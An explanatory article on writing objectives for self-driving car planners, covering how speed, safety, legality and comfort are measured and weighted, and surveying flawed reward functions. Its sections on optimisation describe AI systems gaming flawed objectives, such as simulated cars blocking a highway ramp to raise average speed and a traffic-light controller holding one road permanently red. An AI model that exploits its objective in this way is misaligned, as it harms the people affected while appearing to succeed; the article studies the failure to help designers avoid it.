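# Specifying objectives for self-driving cars: trade-offs among speed, safety, legality and comfort

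## The driving task and what a complete objective would be

A self-driving car uses software to steer, brake and accelerate in place of a human driver. The software repeats four steps several times a second. Perception turns readings from cameras and other sensors into a picture of nearby vehicles, people and road markings. Prediction estimates where those vehicles and people will go next. The planner chooses where the car should go, and a controller turns that choice into steering angles and pedal pressure. Some recent systems use one neural network trained to do most of these steps together, an approach called end-to-end driving, but many of them still choose among several possible movements.

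An objective ranks a self-driving car's possible behaviours from better to worse so that the car can choose among them. Somebody has to write the objective or arrange for software to learn it. This is hard because a good trip is quick, safe, lawful and comfortable, and these goals often conflict.

### How a planner picks a movement

Planners deal in trajectories. A trajectory is the path and speeds of the car over time, with the movements of everyone around it. Rao, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration*, built a planner in which the steps are easy to follow. It takes in camera images, the car's own recent motion and a navigation command, and produces 64 candidate trajectories. Each covers four seconds, as eight positions and headings half a second apart. A further part of the network, the scorer, then estimates how every candidate would turn out, and the estimates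 go into one formula:

score = (no at-fault collision) × (stays on drivable area) × (5 × progress + 5 × time to collision + 2 × comfort) ÷ 12

Each entry lies between 0 and 1, and the car chooses the candidate with the highest score. Since the first two entries multiply everything else, a candidate that scores zero for collisions scores zero overall, however fast or smooth it is.

The formula comes from NAVSIM, a public benchmark that grades planners on recorded traffic scenes. A simulated controller tracks the planner's four-second trajectory, and NAVSIM grades the resulting motion, which may differ slightly from the planned trajectory (*FPD-Drive*, 2026).

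Proposing trajectories and scoring them are separable tasks. *Designing Versatile Samples for Learned Trajectory Scoring* (2026) froze two existing planners, one producing 20 candidates per scene and the other 8, and trained new scorers to choose among the candidates. A different scorer can make the same planner drive differently, but no scorer can choose a good trajectory if every candidate is bad.

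Engineers write objectives in several forms. A reward function gives a number for each step or outcome, to be maximised. A cost function gives a number to be minimised, and Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, treat it as a reward function multiplied by minus one. If the car is in state s₁, takes action a₁ and arrives in state s₂, the reward for that step is R(s₁, a₁, s₂). The value of a whole trajectory τ is the sum of its steps:

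G(τ) = R(s₁, a₁, s₂) + R(s₂, a₂, s₃) + …

A policy is the rule, written or learned, that the car uses to pick an action in each situation. Its quality is the average of G(τ) over the trajectories it produces.

An objective can be used in two main ways. A planner like the one Rao and colleagues built computes its score on the road, at every decision. In reinforcement learning, where software improves by trial and reward, engineers use the reward function beforehand, usually in simulation, to train a policy that can later act without computing any reward. A flawed objective does damage in both cases, and better optimisation does not fix it, since a perfect optimiser would only pursue the flawed objective more exactly.

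### Four goals that conflict on ordinary roads

*From Operational Design Domain to Action* (Shinde, Hajieghrary and Hurtado, 2026), written by three employees of the self-driving truck developer Torc Robotics, groups what a self-driving vehicle must achieve under safety, compliance, comfort and efficiency. Efficiency covers trip time, energy use and completing the journey; "speed" is a convenient short name for the part that most often causes trouble. Compliance covers both traffic law and unwritten norms such as courtesy and predictability, which are harder to formalize. The paper does not rank the four properties. All of them apply at once, and specification is hardest where they conflict.

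Any two of speed, safety, legality and comfort can conflict on a routine drive. Passing a row of parked cars quickly saves time but leaves less room to stop if someone steps out, so speed conflicts with safety. Speed conflicts with legality when a low limit on an empty road adds minutes to the trip, and with comfort when a fast corner presses passengers against the door. Safety conflicts with legality when the car can give a wobbling cyclist more room only by putting a wheel over a line. It conflicts with comfort when a firm stop protects a pedestrian who might step out but jolts the passengers. Legality and comfort conflict when a light changes and only sharp braking will stop the car before the line.

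The goals do not always conflict, which makes simple remedies unreliable. Shinde and colleagues point out that harsh movements, even technically safe ones, often indicate situations that deserve a safety review, so comfort provides some information about safety. Designers also cannot resolve the trade-offs just by making the car more cautious. AIhub's *Designing value-aligned autonomous vehicles* (2025), by Rakow and colleagues, describes two cars meeting where a road narrows. A car that always put efficiency first would seem inconsiderate, while one that stopped at every uncertainty could itself become a hazard.

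Basl and Behrends observe in *Why Everyone Has It Wrong About the Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles* that accident scenarios have dominated popular and academic discussion of the ethics of self-driving cars, and that much of the debate is about "trolley cases". The name comes from a thought experiment in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it towards one person. In the car version, a crash is unavoidable and the software must choose the victim.

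The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich expected to discuss such choices when he joined the lab meetings of automotive engineers at Stanford, but the engineers were discussing how a car should approach a crosswalk. He argues in the World Economic Forum's *Why mundane situations are more complex for self-driving cars* (2018) that the engineers' question was harder. A car moving faster than walking pace cannot avoid hitting a child who runs into the road at the last second, and walking pace is too slow to be practical. Somebody therefore has to decide how much risk to the child to accept in exchange for mobility.

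The same software drives every car in a fleet, so its behavior at crosswalks affects far more people than one driver's habits do. As Himmelreich puts it, "algorithms become policy". Suppose an approach speed carries a one-in-100-million chance of a serious injury at each crosswalk. A person who drives over ten crosswalks a day for 55 years makes about 200,000 crossings and will almost certainly never cause such an injury. A fleet of 100,000 cars, each making 100 crossings a day, makes ten million crossings a day and can expect one such injury every ten days.

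Trolley cases are still of some use because they isolate a single moral variable. They are rare but still relevant, since a car that does meet one will respond somehow. But they assume that outcomes are certain, which they almost never are for a planner. At the crosswalk, a person near the kerb may or may not intend to cross, and deciding which of two people to hit gives little help in deciding how much to slow down for that person.

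### The delivery van

A common situation illustrates most of the difficulty in specifying an objective. A delivery van has stopped in a self-driving car's lane on a two-way street with a solid centre line, and its driver is delivering a parcel. Suppose the lane is 4.5 metres wide and the van, tight against the kerb, takes up 2.1 metres. The car is 2 metres wide including its mirrors. It has three options.

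The car can wait behind the van. This favours legality and comfort and keeps the car away from oncoming traffic, but it sacrifices speed, because the delivery may take 30 seconds or ten minutes. The car can also squeeze past inside its own lane, with 40 centimetres to spare, or about 20 on each side. This favours speed and legality but reduces the safety margin, because a van door may open or the delivery driver may step out from in front. Or the car can cross the line and pass wide. This favours speed, comfort and clearance from the van, but it puts the car in the path of oncoming traffic and is illegal if the solid line forbids the manoeuvre.

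The NAVSIM formula shows how much a manoeuvre's score depends on what the objective includes. If waiting earns nothing for progress and full marks on everything else, it scores (0 + 5 + 2) ÷ 12, or about 0.58. A smooth, wide pass with the oncoming lane empty scores 1. The formula does not take the centre line into account. Rao and colleagues train their scorer to estimate whether a trajectory respects the direction of traffic, and they use that estimate to screen the planner's training examples, but they leave it out of the final score. The formula has no separate term for sideways clearance either, so a squeeze that touches nothing and never heads towards the van can also score 1.

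A later version of the benchmark fills this gap by adding compliance with driving direction and with traffic lights as further multipliers, according to *FPD-Drive*. But a strict penalty would also punish a sensible pass around an obstacle. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) explains that the benchmark therefore ignores a violation if the human driver recorded in the same scene also committed it, for example by briefly entering the opposite lane to get past a static obstacle. Whether the benchmark penalises crossing the line then depends on whether one driver happened to cross it that day, and a car on the road has no such recording to consult.

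### What completeness would require

A complete specification is an objective that ranks every pair of outcomes as the relevant people would, including in situations nobody foresaw. It would have to meet four conditions.

A complete objective must include every outcome that matters. Knox and colleagues list candidates for driving that go well beyond speed, safety, legality and comfort, including fuel consumption, wear on the vehicle, pollution and effects on pedestrians and people in other cars. Leaving an outcome out gives it no weight, as with clearance from the van.

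Each outcome also needs a measurement. A planner can act on the goal "do not alarm the delivery driver" only through a proxy, a measurable stand-in such as distance and passing speed. Proxies fail in particular situations. One published reward function that Knox and colleagues reviewed penalised lane changes. Avoiding lane changes usually goes with steady driving, but the penalty also discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably.

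The objective must then trade the outcomes off correctly. It has to weigh a thirty-second delay against a slightly higher chance of a collision, and with bad weights, crashing can score higher than staying parked. Some designers avoid weights by ranking the goals in rulebooks, which has its own difficulties. The right balance probably also varies with the place and the trip, and Shinde and colleagues know of no published framework for adjusting it to context.

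Finally, the ranking must also be right in cases nobody listed. The van may have its hazard lights on because it has broken down, or a police officer may be waving traffic across the line. A rule that works for an ordinary delivery may fail in either case.

Nobody has a reliable way to check that an objective meets these conditions. Knox and colleagues found no research on measuring how well an objective matches the interests of the people it affects, and those people disagree with each other. Knox and colleagues report that designers often train a policy, watch it drive and judge by eye whether the objective needs changing. Good driving requires less than a complete objective, though. A planner with 64 candidates only has to rank an acceptable one first, and a crude objective may do that on nearly every street.

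The worry about incomplete objectives came from AI research in general. Russell (2014) wrote in *Of myths and moonshine* that a system optimising over n variables, with an objective that depends on only k of them, will often push the rest to extreme values, and people may care about one of those. "You get exactly what you ask for, not what you want," he wrote. In the van scene, an objective that rewarded progress and penalised only contact would favour the shortest path round the van, leaving almost no gap.

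*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) proposed a research agenda for this problem, using a cleaning robot as an example. A robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room will knock over a vase in its way. The designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but the room holds many other things the robot could break, and listing them all may not be feasible.

How far this applies to a given car depends on how freely its software can search. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, a forum post, questions whether Russell's claim holds in general. The claim is likely to hold when optimisation forces variables to values they would not otherwise take, but this is less clear when they need only take plausible values. A planner that learned its proposals from slight variations on human driving, like the one by Rao and colleagues, has little opportunity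 to try anything bizarre, while a policy trained from scratch by reinforcement learning has more.

In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) concludes that designers should stop giving machines fixed objectives and build machines that remain uncertain about what people want and learn it from evidence. Value learning means inferring an objective from people's behaviour or judgements instead of writing it by hand. One form, inverse reinforcement learning, infers the rewards that would explain observed behaviour.

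### Telling a wrong objective from other errors

A self-driving car can cause a bad outcome even when its objective is correct. A specification error is a failure in which the car did what its objective favoured. Amodei and colleagues distinguish this from failures in which the designer chose the correct objective but the system acted on poor beliefs about the world. *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (2020) makes a similar distinction, using the example of a robot vacuum cleaner rewarded for collecting dirt. The robot might puncture its own bag so that it can collect the same dirt again, which is a specification error. It might also break a vase because it has never encountered a fragile object, which is a robustness failure.

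Suppose the car crosses the centre line to pass the van and hits an oncoming cyclist. The perception system may have missed the cyclist, the prediction system may have wrongly forecast that the cyclist would slow down, or the controller may have steered wider than the planned path. It is also possible that all of these worked and the objective gave the time saved more weight than the risk. A useful test is to imagine the same scene with perfect perception, accurate forecasts and exact control. If the car would still have pulled out, the objective needs correcting. If it would have waited, better sensors or forecasts may be the remedy, and changing the objective could make the car drive worse in other situations.

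Real incidents are seldom easy to classify as either perception errors or faults in the scoring formula. A learned scorer can cause confusion because it estimates collisions and progress from camera images, so a misread image produces a wrong score. An engineer who looks only at the final score may blame the formula for a perception error.

The objective also determines how certain the car must be before it acts. Suppose the software estimates a 98 per cent chance that the oncoming lane is clear, and the car pulls out to pass the van. If a cyclist was there, perception fell short, but the objective determined that 98 per cent was enough to justify saving half a minute. An objective that gave more weight to injury relative to delay would have kept the car behind the van until it had a better view.

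## Measuring speed, safety, legality and comfort

An attribute is one measured quantity in a self-driving car's objective, such as travel time or distance from the nearest pedestrian. Engineers need at least one attribute for each goal before they can trade the goals against each other. Knox and colleagues tried to write attributes for progress, obeying the law and passenger experience, and had difficulty with all three.

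### Progress

Their candidate for progress is the share of the route that the car covers in each time step:

progress at step t = (distance left at step t − 1, minus distance left at step t) ÷ length of the whole route

The steps add up to 1 over a completed trip. The formula gives every metre the same value, which causes a problem. Suppose one ride service always stops exactly halfway, while another completes half its trips and cancels the rest before setting off. Both average 0.5, but the second at least leaves passengers at home when it cancels, and Knox and colleagues would much rather use it.

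A yes-or-no attribute for reaching the destination distinguishes these two services, but it gives the same value to a drop-off 100 metres short as to one five kilometres short. The value of a partial trip also depends on the passenger's plans. Someone going to a drug store for urgent medicine loses more by being dropped short than someone going for a snack, and the car usually has no information about the purpose of the trip.

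Other formulas also have gaps. In *ScenicRules*, Chang, Beyazit and colleagues (2026) wrote 19 driving goals as formulas for a benchmark. The progress formula requires the whole car to be inside the target area at some moment, so a taxi that drove through without stopping would satisfy it. Naidja, Font and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Holistic Multi-Criteria Trajectory Evaluation Framework for Autonomous Driving*, use total travel time, which does not count delays before pickup. Shinde and colleagues list pickup punctuality as a separate requirement for robotaxis and consider efficiency the least well specified of the four goals in academic work.

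### Safety

Most drives, even careless ones, end without a crash, so crash counts rarely distinguish careful manoeuvres from reckless ones. Engineers instead use surrogate safety measures, which estimate how close road users came to crashing. *hia-gat* (2026), a method for predicting conflicts on freeways, uses these measures because crash records are rare and thinly spread.

The best-known surrogate is time to collision, the gap between two vehicles divided by the speed at which it is closing. A car travelling at 20 metres per second, 30 metres behind a lorry travelling at 15, has a time to collision of 30 ÷ 5 = 6 seconds. The measure assumes that both vehicles keep their present speeds. If the car follows five metres behind the lorry at exactly the same speed, the gap is not closing and time to collision is undefined, although the car would hit the lorry if the lorry braked hard. Chang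 and colleagues instead assume that pedestrians and cyclists suddenly stop, so two teams can report "time to collision" and mean different things.

Clearance is the shortest distance between the car and another road user. Chang and colleagues measure how far it falls below a required minimum. This detects when the car drives too close past a delivery van, which time to collision misses. But clearance ignores speed, so passing 20 centimetres from a cyclist scores the same at walking pace as at 50 kilometres per hour.

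Kinetic energy, ½ × mass × speed², helps to grade collisions by severity. Chang and colleagues grade a car's collision with a pedestrian by adding the energy the car loses to the energy the pedestrian gains. An 80-kilogram person knocked from standstill to 5 metres per second gains 1 kilojoule, and one knocked to 10 metres per second gains 4 kilojoules. The formula leaves out the person's age and how they were struck, and it gives zero for every near miss.

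Naidja and colleagues combine speed and clearance by drawing an ellipse around each vehicle. From the vehicle's centre, the ellipse extends lengthwise by half the vehicle's length plus the distance it would travel at its current speed in a chosen time. If that time is two seconds, the ellipse around a 4.5-metre car extends about 22 metres from the centre at 10 metres per second and 42 metres at 20. The safety score is the area where two ellipses overlap or, if they don't overlap, the gap between them. This score accounts for fast, close passes, but someone still has to choose the time and the side margin.

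### Legality

Software can often check whether a car broke a rule, but it is harder to quantify how serious the violation was. Knox and colleagues consider using the legal penalty, but penalties include fines, hours lost to police and courts, and occasionally time in prison, with no obvious conversion between them. A designer would also need the laws and penalties of every region. If the attribute counts only penalties the car incurs, running a red light on a street with no police or cameras adds no penalty.

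Penalties also leave out the burden that breaking the law places on everyone else, including the police. Adding that burden could count some harm twice, because a separate attribute for collisions may already include it.

Chang and colleagues measure the violation itself. For speeding, they square the largest excess over the limit, so a car that reaches 20 kilometres per hour over scores four times as badly as one that reaches 10 over, however long either one speeds. For driving on the wrong side, they add up over time the area of the car that is over the line. Both measures are easy to compute, but the first is a squared speed and the second an area, and neither converts naturally into a fine or an injury.

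### Comfort

Comfort seems easier to measure because it can be described with physical quantities. Acceleration is the change in speed per second. In a bend, the car also accelerates sideways, by an amount equal to its speed multiplied by its rate of turn. Jerk is the change in acceleration per second. A driver who takes one second to build up to braking at 2 metres per second squared produces a jerk of 2 metres per second cubed. Reaching the same braking in a fifth of a second produces a jerk of 10, and passengers' heads nod forward.

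Rothenhäusler et al. (2026), in *Comfort by Construction*, calculate these quantities from the car's actual motion rather than the commands it receives. They take their limits from profiles of different driving styles, which allow harder braking than acceleration. *Deep reinforcement learning-based longitudinal control strategy for automated vehicles at signalised intersections* (2025) cites evidence of a strong linear correlation between jerk and how people rate a ride. Its reward function uses limits of 2 metres per second squared for acceleration and 4 for braking.

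These measures miss a common unpleasant experience described by Knox and colleagues. When a driver brakes later than a passenger would, the passenger briefly fears that the driver has not noticed the hazard. A car approaching a stop line at 10 metres per second must start braking 25 metres away if it brakes at 2 metres per second squared, but can wait until about 17 metres away if it brakes at 3. Both stops end at the line and stay within a braking limit of 4 metres per second squared, so both get the same value on a pass-or-fail comfort attribute. In the later stop, however, the car travels about eight metres further at full speed, for most of a second, with no sign that it will brake. Acceleration and jerk are both zero then, so the formula gives a perfect comfort score to the most frightening part of the stop.

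*Facial Emotion Recognition does not detect feeling unsafe in automated driving* (van Elburg, Gkentsidis and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that supports the idea that comfort depends on more than motion. Thirty-two people rode in a moving simulator that drove them round a bend to a stop sign, in a calm or a more dynamic style, and turned a knob to rate their comfort continuously. In some runs a pedestrian crossed at the sign. Apart from the length of the standstill, the motion was the same with and without the pedestrian. The pedestrian made no difference to comfort in the calm style but doubled the drop in comfort in the dynamic style. Before the later runs, the researchers had told participants that they might hit the pedestrian, which may have strengthened the effect.

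Measuring the passenger directly has problems too. Surveys disrupt rides and rely on biased self-reports, so Knox and colleagues raise the possibility of observing whether passengers use the service again. Facial expressions were a poor measure of discomfort in the simulator. Of the 24 people whose faces van Elburg and colleagues could analyse, 15 showed no detectable reaction to the critical event, and the software classified 8 of the other 9 as happy at some point. A model that used vehicle motion and skin conductance followed the reported discomfort much better.

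### How the choice of formula changes the verdict

After choosing what to measure, engineers must decide how to turn a series of measurements into one score. Chang and colleagues normally score clearance by its worst moment, but also tried adding up every shortfall along the trajectory. The two methods can rank trajectories differently.

Suppose the required clearance from the delivery van is one metre, and the software checks it five times as the car passes. Trajectory A keeps that clearance except for a moment beside the van's open door, when it gets too close. Trajectory B is slightly too close throughout.

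| | Clearance at each check (metres) | Worst shortfall | Sum of shortfalls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory A | 1.2, 1.0, 0.4, 1.0, 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Trajectory B | 0.7, 0.7, 0.7, 0.7, 0.7 | 0.3 | 1.5 |

Trajectory B is better when scored by its worst moment, but trajectory A is better when scored by the sum. A yes-or-no rule cannot rank them because both break it. The sum also penalises the car for slowing down. If the car follows B at half the speed, it spends twice as long beside the van and its total doubles to 3.0.

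How often this matters depends on the rule. Chang and colleagues compared their formulas with human judgements of pairs of trajectories in 92 traffic scenes. Scoring clearance by the sum instead of the worst moment changed the preferred trajectory in only 6 pairs and left agreement with people at about 81 per cent. Testing whether the centre of the car, instead of the whole car, was on the correct side of the road changed 69 preferences and lowered agreement to about 79 per cent.

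A loose threshold can make an attribute almost irrelevant. *When the Score Becomes the Target* (Zhu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) reports that trajectories failed the NAVSIM benchmark's pass-or-fail comfort term in only 0.14 per cent of evaluations, so the term almost never affects which trajectory scores highest, despite its weight in the formula.

### What optimisation does to a missing or badly measured goal

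*Zero-Human Demonstration End-to-end Autonomous Driving with Trajectory Scorer* (2025) measured the effect of leaving progress out of the training objective. A planner trained only on safety rewards scored 98.6 out of 100 for avoiding at-fault collisions, but it made poor progress and scored 72.0 overall. Adding a reward for progress raised the overall score to 82.4.

Redundant attributes cause the opposite problem, counting an outcome twice. An objective that penalises both collisions and repair bills counts crash damage to the car twice. The designer cannot drop either penalty, because the collision penalty also covers injured people and the repair bill also covers ordinary wear. Knox and colleagues suggest splitting the collision penalty into harm to people and animals, harm to objects, and repairs to the car, then deleting the last part because the repair bill already covers it.

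Goodhart's law holds that a proxy stops being reliable once people aim for it. Korecki, Dailisan and Carissimo (2023) give an example from traffic lights in *Dynamic Value Alignment Through Preference Aggregation of Multiple Objectives*. To cut emissions, which are highest when cars pull away from a stop, they rewarded a simulated controller for reducing the number of stops. The controller gave one road a permanent green light and the other a permanent red, so cars on the first road never stopped, and cars on the second stopped once and never moved again.

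Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved conditions under which this kind of failure must happen. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. Resources are limited, so beyond some point raising one attribute means lowering another. The machine's objective depends on only some of these attributes, and the machine keeps raising its score towards the highest value it can reach. If this process settles, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value, because the machine can lower any omitted attribute still above its minimum and use the freed resources to raise one that the objective includes.

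Their main theorem is that the machine will eventually push the person's wellbeing below any given level, however low, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. This holds for every incomplete objective of this kind exactly when, for each level of wellbeing, the achievable states at least that good form a compact set. Roughly, this means that a large enough change to the world in any direction is either impossible or leaves the person worse off than that level.

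A car's trade-off between progress p and clearance c can illustrate the theorem. Let p + c be at most 10, and let a person's wellbeing be ln p + ln c, where ln is the natural logarithm. The objective rewards only progress. At the starting point, p = 2 and c = 8, wellbeing is 2.77. Optimisation first raises it to 3.22 at p = 5 and c = 5, then lowers it to 2.20 at p = 9 and c = 1, and to −2.30 at p = 9.99 and c = 0.01. Wellbeing falls without limit as clearance approaches zero.

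The theorem's assumptions limit how it applies to real cars. It describes where optimisation ends up, not how far a planner gets by picking one of 64 humanlike trajectories. It also requires the omitted attribute's minimum possible value to be low enough. A car whose objective ignores clearance but heavily penalises contact may make many close passes, but the harm from these is limited. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also proved that the loss disappears if the machine holds all the omitted attributes constant, though they acknowledge that such a machine is hard to build. Another remedy is for the person to keep updating the objective, which guarantees improvement if the machine wastes no resources, changes the world slowly enough, and always works on the attributes the person currently cares about most. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) cites the theorem among works on limiting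 how hard a system optimises.

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) simulated cars merging from a ramp onto a highway. Reinforcement learning controlled some of the cars, and a standard model of human driving controlled the rest. The true goal was to keep commutes short and acceleration low, but the reward used average speed in place of commute time. Small neural networks learned to merge, which slowed the highway traffic slightly. But larger networks stopped their own cars on the ramp. Average speed rose because the many cars on the highway no longer had to make room, while average commute time rose because the people on the ramp were stuck.

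Average speed hid the problem because it can be higher when cars stop on the ramp than when they merge. Suppose 18 cars are on the highway and 2 are on the ramp. If the two merge and all 20 cars travel at 18 metres per second, the average is 18. If the two stop and the other 18 travel at 22, the average is 19.8.

The change from merging to stopping came suddenly as the networks grew, so good behaviour in a small network was little evidence that a larger one would behave well. Pan and colleagues tested nine flawed rewards across traffic, epidemic control, blood-sugar control and a video game. Five led to worse results on the true goal, four of them with a similarly sudden shift. The other four rewards did not, including a traffic reward that gave too little weight to acceleration. The proxy and the true goal usually rose together in every case except the merging reward based on average speed,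 so checking for that correlation would not have been enough to detect the problem.

Later work on learned planners has found the same effect in a milder form. Zhu and colleagues compared planners before and after optimisation, including ReCogDrive, which first imitated human drivers and then trained by reinforcement learning on the original NAVSIM score. That score does not include driving direction. After reinforcement learning, the smaller version of ReCogDrive scored 0.905, up from 0.863, but its compliance with driving direction fell from 0.980 to 0.967. The measured variation in heading along its planned paths more than tripled. To confirm that the score does not measure direction, Zhu and colleagues built 42 pairs of trajectories that matched in other respects, but one of each pair drove the wrong way for almost nine metres on average. The mean difference in score was about 0.00002.

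These losses are small and not inevitable. NoRD, a planner trained on the same score, improved from 0.738 to 0.846 overall and from 0.946 to 0.963 on direction, though it started from a lower level. ReCogDrive's score also rose on the benchmark's later version, which does penalise driving the wrong way, because its other gains outweighed the loss. Thresholds also hid some changes. On nuPlan, another benchmark, reinforcement learning raised a planner's overall score and its peak jerk, but the pass rate for comfort barely changed.

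Some designers now look for such gaps before training. *Driving Intents Amplify Planning-Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a reward based on human ratings of trajectories. The official score checks the car's position only three and five seconds ahead, so a planner could deviate in between without losing points. The training reward therefore checks every second from one to five. The official score also counts only the best match among up to three rated trajectories, so a planner could copy whichever was easiest. To prevent this, the training reward uses a weighted average of all of them.

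## Adding the goals together with weights

Engineers who have a number for each goal usually combine the numbers by multiplying each attribute by a weight and adding the results. For a trajectory τ with attributes x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on, the objective is

G(τ) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + …

Attributes that the designer wants more of, such as progress, get positive weights. Collisions, delay and jerk get negative ones.

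### Every set of weights sets a price

Suppose an objective subtracts 1 point for each minute of travel and 10,000 points for a crash. Overtaking a slow tractor would save a minute but add some risk. If the extra crash risk is 1 in 20,000, overtaking gains 1 point and loses half a point on average, so the car overtakes. If the extra risk is 1 in 5,000, overtaking still gains 1 point but loses 2 on average, so the car stays behind. The gain and loss balance when the extra risk is 1 in 10,000, which is the weight on a minute divided by the weight on a crash. This ratio sets how much extra crash risk the car will take to save a minute.

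Any weighted sum that includes both time and crashes sets how much extra crash risk is worth a minute saved, whether or not the designer worked it out. The car's choices depend only on the ratios between the weights, so multiplying every weight by ten leaves those choices unchanged. The weights also set how much jerk is worth a minute saved, and how many minutes the car must save to justify putting a wheel over the centre line.

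Weights can imply startling trade-offs. The open-source driving simulator CARLA was published in 2017 with a reward function. According to Knox and colleagues, this function gave the car 1 point for each metre of progress, and deducted 2 points for moving fully onto the sidewalk and 0.00002 points for a collision that did the maximum damage. Counting only these deductions for collisions, one metre of progress would make up for 50,000 of them. In practice, a collision reduced the car's score by more than that, because it ended the drive and the car could earn no more points.

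### The indifference point

Knox and colleagues use a test that reveals an objective's tolerance for crashes even when its designer never stated one. It compares three trajectories: a trip that reaches the destination, a car that stays parked, and a trip that ends in a crash halfway. Let p be the probability that a trip succeeds, so that the crash risk is 1 − p. The objective rates driving and staying parked as equally good when

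G(parked) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

Suppose a successful trip scores 100, staying parked scores 0, and a crash halfway through a trip scores −900. At the indifference point, driving and staying parked have the same expected score, so 0 = 100p − 900(1 − p), where p is the probability of a successful trip. This gives p = 0.9, or nine successful trips for every crash. If each trip is 10 kilometres long, the successful trips cover 90 kilometres and the failed one covers 5. Driving therefore scores better on average than staying parked as long as the car crashes less than once every 95 kilometres, even though a penalty of 900 looks severe beside a reward of 100.

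Now suppose the designer requires at least a million kilometres per crash. The car must complete 99,999.5 successful trips for each failed one, and each success earns 100 points. The halfway crash must therefore score −9,999,950, about 11,000 times as bad as before.

A million kilometres is close to the average distance driven per police-reported crash in the United States. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate of 829,000 kilometres for human drivers, and another of 24,800 kilometres per crash in San Francisco. In the example above, matching the first figure takes a crash score of about −8.3 million, and matching the second takes about −250,000. A designer who wants a car "as safe as a human driver" therefore still has to decide which crashes count and on which roads.

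### Eight checks on published reward functions

Knox and colleagues surveyed 19 papers that used reinforcement learning for self-driving, most of them from leading robotics and machine-learning venues. They studied ten closely and wrote to the researchers for missing details. They applied eight checks. Failing any of the first five shows a flaw in the reward function, while failing one of the last three is only a warning.

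| Check | What counts as failing | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reward shaping | Rewarding a way of driving instead of its results, with no guarantee that this does no harm | 13 of 19 used shaping; 2 more arguably did |
| Order of preference | Ranking two trajectories the opposite way from people | 7 of 9 scored a halfway crash above staying parked |
| Indifference point | Accepting more risk than people would | All 9 accepted more crashes than a drunk teenage driver causes |
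| Loopholes | Rewarding bad behaviour that the software can learn | No catastrophic case; one mild one |
| Missing attributes | Leaving out an outcome that matters | All 10 left out at least one |
| Redundant attributes | Counting an outcome twice | No count given |
| Trial and error | Adjusting the reward until the trained car drives well | All 8 teams that described their process |
| Incomplete description | Publishing too little to reconstruct the task | 9 of 10 |

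The second and third checks applied to only nine of the functions, because collisions seemed impossible in the tenth paper's task. Seven of the nine, including CARLA's, wrongly ranked a crash above staying parked. On a one-kilometre route, CARLA's function gave 501 for crashing halfway, 0 for staying parked and 1,003 for finishing. Under such a function, driving scores better than staying parked however high the risk of a crash.

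The two functions that scored a parked car above a crash were still very lenient about crashes. One, from a system for driving through crowds, subtracted 1 point per second and a further 1,000 × (v² + 0.5) for a collision at v metres per second. A successful 40-metre trip took about 30 seconds and scored about −31, while a crash halfway at the car's average speed would score roughly −2,340. A parked car lost points until the 120-second time limit and scored −120, so driving scored better on average than waiting unless the car crashed more than once per 1.02 kilometres. The other function subtracted 10 points for a collision and added 1 for reaching the far side of a junction. Its break-even point was one crash per 0.11 kilometres.

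For comparison, Knox and colleagues estimated the crash rate of drunk American drivers aged 16 or 17 by multiplying the age group's rate of police-reported crashes by 37. The strictest of the nine functions would allow about 2,000 times as many crashes per kilometre as these drivers have. One of the nine functions was written for a racing video game, and the figures rest on assumed trip lengths and speeds, but no plausible change to those assumptions would close the gap.

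The indifference point describes the objective and does not predict how a car trained on it will drive. Even CARLA's function scored a finished trip well above a crash, so training on it still rewarded avoiding crashes. The danger arises when the car has to choose between a risky manoeuvre and a safe delay, because the choice then depends on how heavily the objective penalises a crash relative to a delay.

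### Rewarding a way of driving

Much of a trip's value becomes clear only at the end, and software learns slowly from late feedback. Designers therefore add rewards for behaviour that usually leads to a good result, a practice called reward shaping. Reward functions in the survey rewarded cars for staying near the centre of the lane, steering straight and keeping far from other vehicles, and one penalised having the turn signal on.

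Each shaping term also has a weight in the sum, which determines how it trades off against the other terms. One reward function gave half a point for overtaking a vehicle and subtracted 10 points for a collision, so twenty overtakes offset one collision, not counting a small penalty for changing lanes.

Trading one real goal against another can be sensible, since a slightly longer trip may be worth a smoother ride. But nobody benefits when a car gives up something real to earn points for overtaking. A mild case of this occurred in the racing game, where cars took slower lines because the reward encouraged them to stay near the middle of the track.

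Some forms of shaping provably leave the best policy unchanged. A common method assigns a value to every position, such as minus its distance from the destination, and rewards the car for the change in value at each step. A car that drives in a circle gains points while approaching the destination and loses the same number while moving away. If the designer rewarded approach but did not penalize retreat, the car could collect points on every lap. Of the ten reward functions that Knox and colleagues studied closely, eight used shaping. None of the eight papers separated the shaping from the real objective or discussed such a guarantee.

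### Tuning by trial and error

Eight research teams described to Knox and colleagues how they designed their weighted sums. All eight judged the sums by watching the trained car drive, and changed the weights or attributes until they were satisfied.

Tuning fits the weights to one learning method, one length of training and one set of roads. If the team later trains for longer or uses a larger network, it optimises the same weighted reward harder than it did during tuning, which is how the simulated cars in the previous section came to block a highway ramp. Tuning also favours the learning method the team used, so later comparisons with other methods are unfair.

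Watching a car drive catches gross faults, which may be why the survey found no catastrophic loopholes, but it is a poor way to set the penalty for a crash. A designer would expect to see no collisions in 500 simulated kilometres from a car that crashes once in a million kilometres, but that result is also quite likely from a car that crashes once in a thousand.

There is a practical reason to keep crash penalties small. Early in training, the software crashes often. If a crash scores −10 million and the car crashes on one trip in ten, driving averages about −1 million a trip, while staying parked scores 0. The software therefore learns, correctly under this scoring, to stay parked, and it never gets the practice it needs to become safe.

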